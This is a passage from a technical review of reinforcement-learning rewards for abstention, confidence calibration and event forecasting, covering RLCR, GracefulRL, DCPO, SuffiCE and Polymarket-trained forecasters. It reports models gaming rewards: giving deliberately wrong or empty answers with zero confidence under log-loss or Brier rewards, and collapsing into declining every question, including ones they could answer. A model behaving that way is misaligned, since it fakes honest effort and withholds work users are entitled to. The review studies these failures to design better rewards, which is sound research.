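A three-way reward can also stop a model from learning the task. Early in training, the model may be wrong so often that abstaining gets a higher average reward than answering. If it starts abstaining on every rollout, every rollout gets the same reward, so training no longer pushes it to try, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

Arora and colleagues demonstrated this by using RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, to train a small network that could either solve a maze or walk to an easily reached safe square. When the safe square was worth 0.1, the network stopped using it, and at 0.2 it learned to solve some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 up, it went only to the safe square. On mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO at c = 0.4 also ended up declining every training question.

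GracefulRL replaces the average reward with this objective:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the objective strongly discourages giving up altogether. On the mathematics task where RLOO collapsed, the model trained with GracefulRL answered 21% of questions correctly and abstained on 58%.

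The formula encourages some guessing even when the model's chance of being right is below c. Suppose the model would get a question right with probability q if it answered. If q is at least c, the best policy is always to answer, as with the ordinary three-way reward. If q is lower, the best policy is to answer a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the model should guess on a third of its attempts, whereas under the ordinary reward it should always abstain. This may be part of why the cautious model on AIME was right on at most 67% of the problems it answered, well short of 80%.

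The protection also depends on an occasional success. If all the rollouts in a group abstain, GracefulRL gives them equal weight too, and the group provides no signal. This fits the researchers' finding that larger groups helped most when c was high.

Collapse is not always permanent. In the logic-puzzle experiments, the λ = 10 model declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only about 10% by step 300. The λ = 20 model never recovered and declined everything. Its error rate was zero, so a trainer would have to plot right answers and abstentions as well to see the problem.

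A more cautious model can also succeed more often. In Minesweeper, where avoiding mines without finishing the board counts as a safe fallback, GracefulRL with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%.

### Declining questions the model could answer

A reward can favor abstention so strongly that the model never gains by answering. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives 1 to any response that doesn't contradict a set of retrieved documents and 0 to any that does. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it always gets 1, the most an answer can get. This reverses the correctness reward by setting the threshold for answering at 100%.

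The method also keeps the model answering by penalizing drift from the original model, which already answered most questions, and by stopping training if any of several general ability scores drops by more than 10%. On short factual questions, the method cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, and the model kept its accuracy when the researchers told it to make its best guess. The result is encouraging, but how often the model abstains depends on the strength of the drift penalty and when training stops. Neither corresponds to anything a user could state about how harmful an error would be. Like EvidenceRL, the method doesn't account for whether the documents are reliable.

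A model can also learn to decline a whole topic or type of question. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their λ = 1 model declined about 60% of hard logic puzzles and 10% of easy ones, which they take as evidence of good judgment. But the model trained without a penalty got only about 10% to 20% of puzzles wrong, and at λ = 1 a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The λ = 1 model may have declined puzzles it could have solved because they were hard. Or it may have started declining hard puzzles early in training and so never learned to solve them.

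A tester could distinguish between these explanations by making the model answer the questions it declined. If it gets more than λ/(1 + λ) of them right, it is abstaining too often. The tester should do this separately for each topic, because excessive caution about medicine and overconfidence about history could cancel out in the average.

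## Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

A three-way reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. Users who tolerate more or less risk than the trainer assumed would be better off with an estimate of that chance, since they could apply their own thresholds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. RLCR makes the model state a confidence with every answer and scores both.

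### The RLCR reward

The reward is the correctness reward minus a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 20%, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

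p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, and any other stated confidence lowers the expected reward. With honest confidence, the expected reward is therefore p². This is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. Damani and colleagues' theorem covers both incentives, for calibration and for correctness.

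RLCR is closely related to the three-way reward. Suppose the trainer draws a hidden threshold t for each question, and the model's answer counts only if its stated confidence q is above t. A right answer then earns 1 and a wrong one −t/(1 − t). If the thresholds have density 2(1 − t), which makes low ones more common, the average reward for stating q is the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove a more general result. If a smooth reward never lets a model gain by misstating its confidence or by giving an answer less likely to be right, that reward is a mixture of threshold rewards like this one, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers.

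Unlike the correctness reward, RLCR provides a signal even when every rollout on a question is wrong, because it gives a higher reward to rollouts with lower stated confidence.

### Why log loss fails

Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem a natural substitute for the Brier penalty. A right answer would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The best confidence to state is still p, but the average reward for stating it is:

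p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative for any chance between 0 and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1, which is 0.

| Chance of being right | Average reward with Brier penalty | Average reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

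A model that maximized the log-loss version would answer honestly above 65% and write nonsense below it. A larger reward for right answers shrinks the problem but does not remove it, because log loss has no upper limit. Even if a right answer were worth 5 points, nonsense would still score higher when the chance of being right was below about 2%. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier penalty causes the same problem at any weight above 1. At a weight of 2, an honest answer with probability p of being right scores 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%.

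Damani and colleagues produced the failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next one, but it could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with log loss, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. With RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. In a separate experiment, a model trained on the Brier penalty alone also fell to 0% accuracy, giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

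The danger is less certain on real questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a log-loss reward on factual questions and found no sign of deliberate errors, though the model did slightly worse than RLCR. Tan and colleagues, however, found that models selectively gamed such rewards on practical datasets.

### The HotpotQA experiment

HotpotQA contains factual questions that each require information from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 of these questions, each presented with eight paragraphs. The eight included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and its confidence. For comparison, they also trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone and asked for its confidence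 afterwards.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, both relevant paragraphs present | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs often missing | RLVR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| | RLCR | 44.4% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Average of six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
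| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's ECE matches its error rate in every test, as happens when a model claims near certainty every time. RLCR corrected this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still reached 0.09 without the analysis. A model trained with a three-way reward had an ECE of 0.31 when the researchers told it never to abstain, which fits the idea that training on a single threshold does little to calibrate confidence on the rest of the scale.

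A model that is right 62% of the time could beat RLCR's ECE of 0.03 by stating 62% confidence in every answer. Its ECE would be zero and its Brier score about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for RLVR, so constant confidence would have achieved most of RLCR's improvement. RLCR did use a wide range of confidences, and their overall level was right, but they only modestly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.69.

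The AUROC of 0.80 when paragraphs were missing is more encouraging, because it suggests that the model detected gaps in its evidence. But the test showed each question with only one set of paragraphs, so a model could get the same score by recognizing which questions are hard. The experiment also varied only the amount of evidence, not its reliability, so the model could not learn from it which sources were unreliable.

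The results on other datasets suggest that the model partly learned the typical success rate of its training questions. On SimpleQA, it was right 12.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.34. An error that large is possible only if the model was mostly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been mostly underconfident there.

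### Confidence values the model never tries

RLCR worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR, and its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model produces, and before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

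The paper proves that the push toward a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but gives 95% as its confidence in 99 of every 100 attempts and 30% in the other one. The push toward 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model gave the two numbers equally often. In a group of eight rollouts, there is a 92% chance that none gives 30%.

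When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model had moved between a few high confidence values until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Qwen3-14B's mean confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 through 437 steps of RLCR-style training on trivia questions, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. That run had little tuning, so it shows only that the method doesn't work automatically.

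Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model succeeds 40% of the time, its right attempts get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, which average to 40% across all attempts. The researchers then balance the examples so that every target appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 benchmarks, CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, with comparable accuracy. RLCR's theorem was correct, but training can reinforce the best confidence value only if the model has tried it.

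### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy and training for calibration work against each other. They consider an overconfident model that is somewhat more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right answers more common, which raises the model's average confidence. But better calibration requires that average to fall. They prove that, under these assumptions, the gradients for the two goals (the directions of fastest improvement) point partly against each other.

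This doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, which identifies what earns the most reward when a model can give any answer with any confidence. The gradient argument concerns only a single update from an overconfident starting point. The two goals can interfere during training and still have the same best outcome, which is the most probable answer, stated with a confidence that equals its chance of being correct.

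The argument is also weaker than it first appears because the calculation holds accuracy fixed, although raising accuracy can also improve calibration. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 90% confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 84%, which is 44 points too high. If training raises its accuracy to 60% without changing those two confidence levels, calibration improves because the gap falls to 26 points, even though average confidence moves in the wrong direction, rising to 86%.

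A more practical problem is that RLCR gives the whole rollout a single reward. At confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but 0.2 at 10%, so a model that honestly reports low confidence on hard questions has little incentive to solve them. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, would restore much of this incentive, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.) Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On three easier mathematics tests, RLCR was more accurate than a GRPO model that also stated its confidence, but on the two hardest it was less accurate, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on one and 24.1% against 28.3% on the other.

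Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), splits each rollout in two. The reasoning and answer get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence statement gets its own advantage based on calibration. These are the averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stating confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
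| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the split | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy, since their calibration errors are nearly the same. Its confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better, with an AUROC of 0.914 on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 0.823 for RLCR. The last row is good evidence that the split matters. However, GRPO scored 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for it, so some of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from having to state a number.

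In theory, the split keeps a model from gaining reward by deliberately answering wrong, even with log loss, because the answer's reward no longer depends on confidence. The paper's gradient argument doesn't depend on this benefit. Ma and colleagues give up some of the benefit by penalizing the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's success rate with the answer's own correctness. Tan and colleagues point out that this penalty isn't a proper scoring rule. With equal weights and a 70% chance of success, the target is 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one, so a model that can't tell whether its answer is right minimizes its expected penalty by stating 85%.

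Splitting the rewards isn't enough by itself. Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence with a Brier reward. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0% and its ECE fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was just 0.53. They suggest an RLVR model may be a poor starting point, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding about narrow ranges of confidence.

### Supervised fine-tuning on decisions

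For tasks with a fixed list of options, a model's confidence can also be the probability it assigns to the option it chooses. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, used this measure to compare supervised fine-tuning with RLVR. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 examples of each of two tasks, everyday multiple-choice questions and judging whether a prompt is safe. The 8-billion-parameter model did as follows:

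| | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | Moderation accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 82.4% | 0.106 | 88.5% | 0.071 |

Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, which failed badly as a reward but is safe here because the trainer scores the probability the model gives to the known right option, whatever the model would have chosen. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a wrong option on purpose. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends training directly on a proper scoring rule when the labels are known, because it has the same optimum as a matching reinforcement learning reward without the noise of sampling.

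The comparison isn't entirely fair to GRPO, because its models reasoned before deciding while the fine-tuned ones answered immediately. Reasoning probably explains the higher accuracy, but it also seems to cause the overconfidence. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per question from the untrained models, at least 94% of the decisions had a probability above 99%. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different decision, the model switched to that decision at least 92% of the time, still with near certainty. The reasoning determines the decision before the model writes it, and the decision's probability mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning supports one option.

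The calibration term in the last row pushes the decision toward certainty when it is right and toward equal probabilities when it is wrong. This reduces overconfidence, but the average target isn't the true probability. If the model gets a two-option question right 80% of the time, the average target is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%, or 90%.

### The same question with different evidence

None of these rewards directly measures whether confidence responds to evidence. Suppose a model has a key document half the time, and answers a question correctly 90% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it. If the model always reports 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on average, even though its confidence doesn't depend on whether it has the document.

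Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, address this with evidence-state calibration, which requires that when the evidence changes, a model's confidence changes by as much as its chance of success. They prove that the squared error of a model's confidence splits into the error in its average confidence on each question and the error in how its confidence changes between different sets of evidence for that question. In the example, the average is exactly right, so the whole error of 0.16 comes from the confidence not changing with the evidence.

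Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to estimate its chance of success before it answers:

1. Take one question and make several versions with different subsets of the evidence.
2. Have a frozen copy of the model answer each version ten times, and record the share of right answers.
3. Ask the model whether it has enough information to answer, and treat its probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more" as its confidence.
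4. Train that probability with log loss to match the recorded success rate.

The method uses supervised fine-tuning, so log loss gives the model no incentive to answer badly. The success rates also reflect what the model already knows, so if it can answer without a document, the method doesn't teach it to claim that it can't.

Before training, models often became more confident with every relevant paragraph, even when the paragraphs didn't settle the question. On three-step MuSiQue questions with only the first two supporting paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B was right 6% of the time but had a confidence of 71%. SuffiCE reduced that confidence to 16%. Across all pairs of versions of a question in which one had more evidence, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Training for the same number of steps on complete evidence alone reached only 0.53,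 so varying the evidence improved the correlation beyond what ordinary calibration training achieved.

In one medical case, training made the model's confidence match its accuracy better, but not fully. A newborn has symptoms of a bowel obstruction, and only a biopsy can confirm Hirschsprung disease. With the history and an X-ray, the model was right in 40% of attempts. Its confidence was 99% before training and 51% afterwards. Adding the biopsy raised its success rate to 100% and the trained model's confidence to 97%. But with the history alone, the trained model's confidence was 50% when its success rate was 20%. Adding a physical examination doubled its success rate to 40%, but its confidence fell slightly, to 47%.

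Li and colleagues' result also suggests that RLCR could be improved simply by training on the same question with different evidence. The RLCR reward already penalizes squared error on every version of a question, so it should then favor sensitivity to evidence. Damani and colleagues removed different paragraphs from different questions, so a model could still estimate difficulty from the question alone.

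To teach calibrated skepticism, the versions would also have to differ in how reliable their evidence is. SuffiCE adds and removes genuine evidence and fills the gaps with irrelevant paragraphs, so a model could do well by checking whether the necessary facts are present and accepting all of them. A trainer could instead show the same claim supported by a source that is right 80% of the time, supported by one that is right 55% of the time, or denied by the more reliable source. A model that accepted every source, or none, would then have the wrong confidence on some versions.

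### Several answers at once

A single confidence doesn't show which other answers the model thinks are likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model list several different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. When only one answer can be right, a formatting rule also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%.

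On HotpotQA questions with one or both relevant paragraphs missing, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way averaged 0.27 right answers per list of three. Three separate attempts by an ordinary RLCR model averaged 0.22 and used almost three times as much text. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the list contained more right answers (0.77 against 0.65), but its top answer was right less often (43% against 55%). The reward counts right answers anywhere in the list, so it doesn't specifically reward putting the best one first.

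## Training on forecasts of real events

Forecasting is probably the strongest case for teaching calibrated skepticism with a verifiable reward, because a model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ends. The evidence available beforehand is usually mixed, since polls can be wrong and officials can break promises, so a model that gives all of it full weight or no weight will forecast badly. Once the outcome is known, a proper scoring rule can grade the forecast directly because it is already a probability.

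The main weakness is that each event happens only once, so a good forecast can easily score worse than a bad one.

### How much luck is in one score

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster says 70% and another says 90%. These are their Brier scores:

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

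The overconfident forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over ten such questions, that forecaster still has a 15% chance of finishing ahead and a 23% chance of tying.

The difference between their scores averages 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.183. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.183 ÷ √n, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors at about 84 questions. Even then, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score about 2% of the time.

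Training can average out this noise over thousands of questions, but only if each update preserves the size of the rewards. Suppose GRPO compares two rollouts on the 70% event, one forecasting 70% and the other 90%, with the negative Brier score as the reward. If the trainer only subtracts the group mean, the 90% forecast gets an advantage of +0.04 when the event happens and −0.16 when it doesn't. That averages −0.02, so training discourages it. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, those advantages become +1 and −1, which average +0.4, so training favors the exaggerated forecast.

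*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result, extending work by Bereket and Leskovec on yes-or-no outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update push forecasts toward a distorted probability, in which outcomes that produce a narrower spread of scores count for more. For a yes-or-no event with a large group of forecasts clustered around one value, the formula implies that the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are close to 70%, the update pushes them toward 84%. Once they reach 84%, the target becomes 93%, and so on toward certainty.

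### A small model trained on prediction markets

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports this overconfidence in practice. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model called an outcome very improbable in its reasoning and then gave it a probability of zero. After training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

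In a second experiment, the researchers added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news and similar data. They tested the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
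| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a related algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training with ReMax closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model was slightly better than o1, which was much larger and one of the strongest models available at the time. However, some of ReMax's advantage may come from combining seven forecasts.

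The market price was much more accurate overall than the model's forecasts, but the forecasts seem to have contained some information that the price didn't reflect. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the ReMax model made a $52 profit on $433 of bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price strongly favored one outcome, betting against the market did no better than chance.

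Without the division, GRPO training also made the model's reasoning switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties that made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

### Replacing the outcome with a past success rate

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) used the task of estimating, at each play of an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. They found that rewarding forecasts against the game's actual result failed, because the single result was too noisy and the updates made the reasoning incoherent. They tried to remove both problems.

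Their solution has two parts. The first is to score the forecast against the rate at which teams in similar situations won past games. If such teams won 70% of the time, a squared-error penalty is 0 for saying 70% and 0.04 for saying 90%, whoever wins this game. The expected gap is the same 0.04 as before, but the result of a single game no longer adds noise. The second is to avoid training the reasoning directly on the reward. Either the model forecasts without reasoning, or the trainer applies a gradient mask, so the model still writes its reasoning but the reward directly adjusts only the forecast that follows.

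Without reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model not trained for the task. But the leading model and a simple statistical table had the same Brier score as the trained model. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information about the game that the other forecasters didn't have. In the masked version, the model's forecast still followed from its reasoning.

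This fix is convincing for football, where thousands of past situations resemble the current one, but it would be much harder to apply to a coup or a court ruling. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that grouping similar situations leaves some noise in the estimated rate. Nor can a model learn from this reward how to use evidence that the grouping leaves out. If the grouping leaves out injuries, a model that correctly lowers its forecast after the quarterback leaves the game will lose reward. Masking protects the reasoning but also prevents training from improving it directly, and the reasoning is where a model would weigh conflicting reports.

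### Training the search and the forecast together

In both experiments, the trainer chose the information the model saw. Ye and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search an archive of dated news and read articles before forecasting. Their training set had 1,028 Polymarket events, all later than the model's release. The model forecast most events on several dates, using only the articles available by each date, which made 3,965 tasks in total. The researchers used GRPO without the division.

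On 230 later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. (Many questions had more than two options, so this version of the score adds the squared errors for all the options and runs from 0 to 2.) To find out where the gain came from, the researchers saved the articles that the model found before and after training, and had both versions forecast from each set without searching:

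| Articles | Untrained model's Brier score | Trained model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Found by the untrained model | 0.702 | 0.642 |
| Found by the trained model | 0.686 | 0.628 |

Every model, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, forecast better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's, but the improvement was small. Most of the trained model's gain came from forecasting better from the same articles, though this shouldn't all be credited to weighing evidence better. With no articles, the untrained model did worse than giving every option an equal chance, which scores 0.771 on this test. Training improved its no-article score by about 0.035, nearly half of the total gain of 0.074. Better searching accounts for roughly a fifth of the total, which leaves about a third for better use of the articles.

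The improvement without articles could come from less overconfidence or from learning how often events of a given kind happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that outcome rewards may encourage models to rely on such base rates. Base rates are a sensible starting point for a forecast, but relying on them isn't the same as being skeptical about evidence. Ye and colleagues also didn't vary the reliability of the articles, so it is unclear whether the trained model had learned to trust good sources more than bad ones.

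Training the model to forecast the same event on several dates helped. A model trained on one date per event, with the same number of rollouts in each update, scored 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Carrying notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the reward didn't depend on whether the notes improved later forecasts.

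The researchers also trained versions with the division restored. These versions' Brier and log scores got steadily worse, but the outcome they rated most likely was right about as often as before, so a trainer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Training a model only on evidence that someone else has collected may make some of its forecasts worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used questions generated from news to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which then forecast about as well as one with 120 billion parameters. When Ye and colleagues applied that method to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score improved on one test but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They think the likely reason is that the model used its tools less after training, 8.3 times per forecast compared with 12.4 before.

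### How good are the leading forecasters?

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). De Neufville, who works with a company that competes in the contest, had cautioned in August that such results were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

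*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a closer comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20.03 points. However, four of the professionals individually ranked above every bot.

The evidence suggests that this progress came mostly from something other than outcome rewards. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines, the forecasting start-up Mantic wrote that the most successful tournament entries had combined an off-the-shelf model with software that gathers relevant information. To its knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, likewise describes the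 leaders as specialized systems from start-ups, with general models about six months behind. After a tournament in fall 2025, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers and concluded that, once everyone used a leading model, the software around it accounted for much of the difference in performance.

The best sign that outcome training works comes from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells it. Its paper *Prediction Market Betting* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on labels derived from real outcomes, ranked first on a live benchmark, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of the researchers on the Polymarket experiment work at the company. Mantic has also experimented with training its own models, and its bot was fifth in the Metaculus Cup in late August, but that ranking doesn't show how much the training contributed. Developers of general models may also train on forecasting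 questions without announcing it.

### Leaked answers and missing ones

Waiting for new events is slow, so most trainers use past events and hide what happened next. A search tool can reveal the outcome if an article has the wrong date. Turtel and colleagues used a language model to flag test questions whose headlines revealed later information, and removed those questions. They didn't apply this check to the training questions. If a training question's headline gives away the outcome, the best forecast is 0% or 100%, so the reward trains the model to forecast as if the news settles the question. Turtel and colleagues used each training question only once, because the model could have memorized the outcome by a second pass.

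The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a trainer collects resolved questions in June, and some ask whether a minister will resign by December. Those questions could have resolved early only if the minister resigned, so the answer is always "yes". The researchers avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

Training on events that haven't happened yet avoids most leaks. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and calculates rewards once the outcomes are known. It reports that forecasts improved over time. But a question about the next decade provides no reward for a decade, and the model will be obsolete by then. Archived events give immediate feedback, but more of them become unusable as newer models are trained on more recent data.

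Large question sets can also contain much less information than they appear to. One election may decide dozens of questions, and an NFL game has well over 100 plays but only one result. If the 84 questions in the earlier example came in 14 groups of six, with a correlation of 0.4 between outcomes in the same group, they would provide only as much information as 84 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 28 independent questions. Ye and colleagues' confidence intervals account for repeated forecasts of the same event, but not for correlation between different events that share a cause.

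Some questions never resolve, such as Alexander's example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Whoever wins, nobody can observe what the market would have done under the other result. Many questions that call for calibrated skepticism also never resolve, such as whether a disputed study is sound or whether a policy caused the fall in crime that followed it. Forecast training can help with these only if what a model learns from predicting elections and product launches carries over.

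## Grading the reasoning steps

We may never know for certain whether a disputed study is sound, so trainers can't score a model's verdict on it the way they would score a forecast, but they can still grade the reasoning. Process supervision gives the model feedback on the steps that led to its answer, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Process supervision might also help when the answer is known, since careful reasoning about misleading evidence can lead to a wrong verdict.

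### One answer, graded both ways

Suppose the claim is that a factory closed in March, and it starts out as likely as not. Two blogs that are each right 60% of the time support it, and a newspaper that is right 80% of the time denies it. As in the earlier example with the same reliabilities, the claim has a 36% chance of being true. One answer weighs the sources and another just counts them:

| | Careful answer | Careless answer |
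|---|---|---|
| Names the sources | Two blogs and a newspaper | Two blogs and a newspaper |
| Judges their reliability | 60% for each blog, 80% for the newspaper | Treats all three alike (wrong) |
| Notes the conflict | The newspaper contradicts the blogs | The newspaper contradicts the blogs |
| Updates | Odds of 2.25 to 4, so 36% | Two against one, so probably true (wrong) |
| Verdict | False | True |
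| Process score | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Outcome score if the claim is false | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome score if the claim is true | 0 | 1 |

Over many such claims, the careful answer averages an outcome score of 0.64 and the careless one 0.36, so rewarding correctness still reinforces careful reasoning on average. But the careless answer gets the higher outcome score on 36% of the claims, whereas the careful answer gets the higher process score on all of them.

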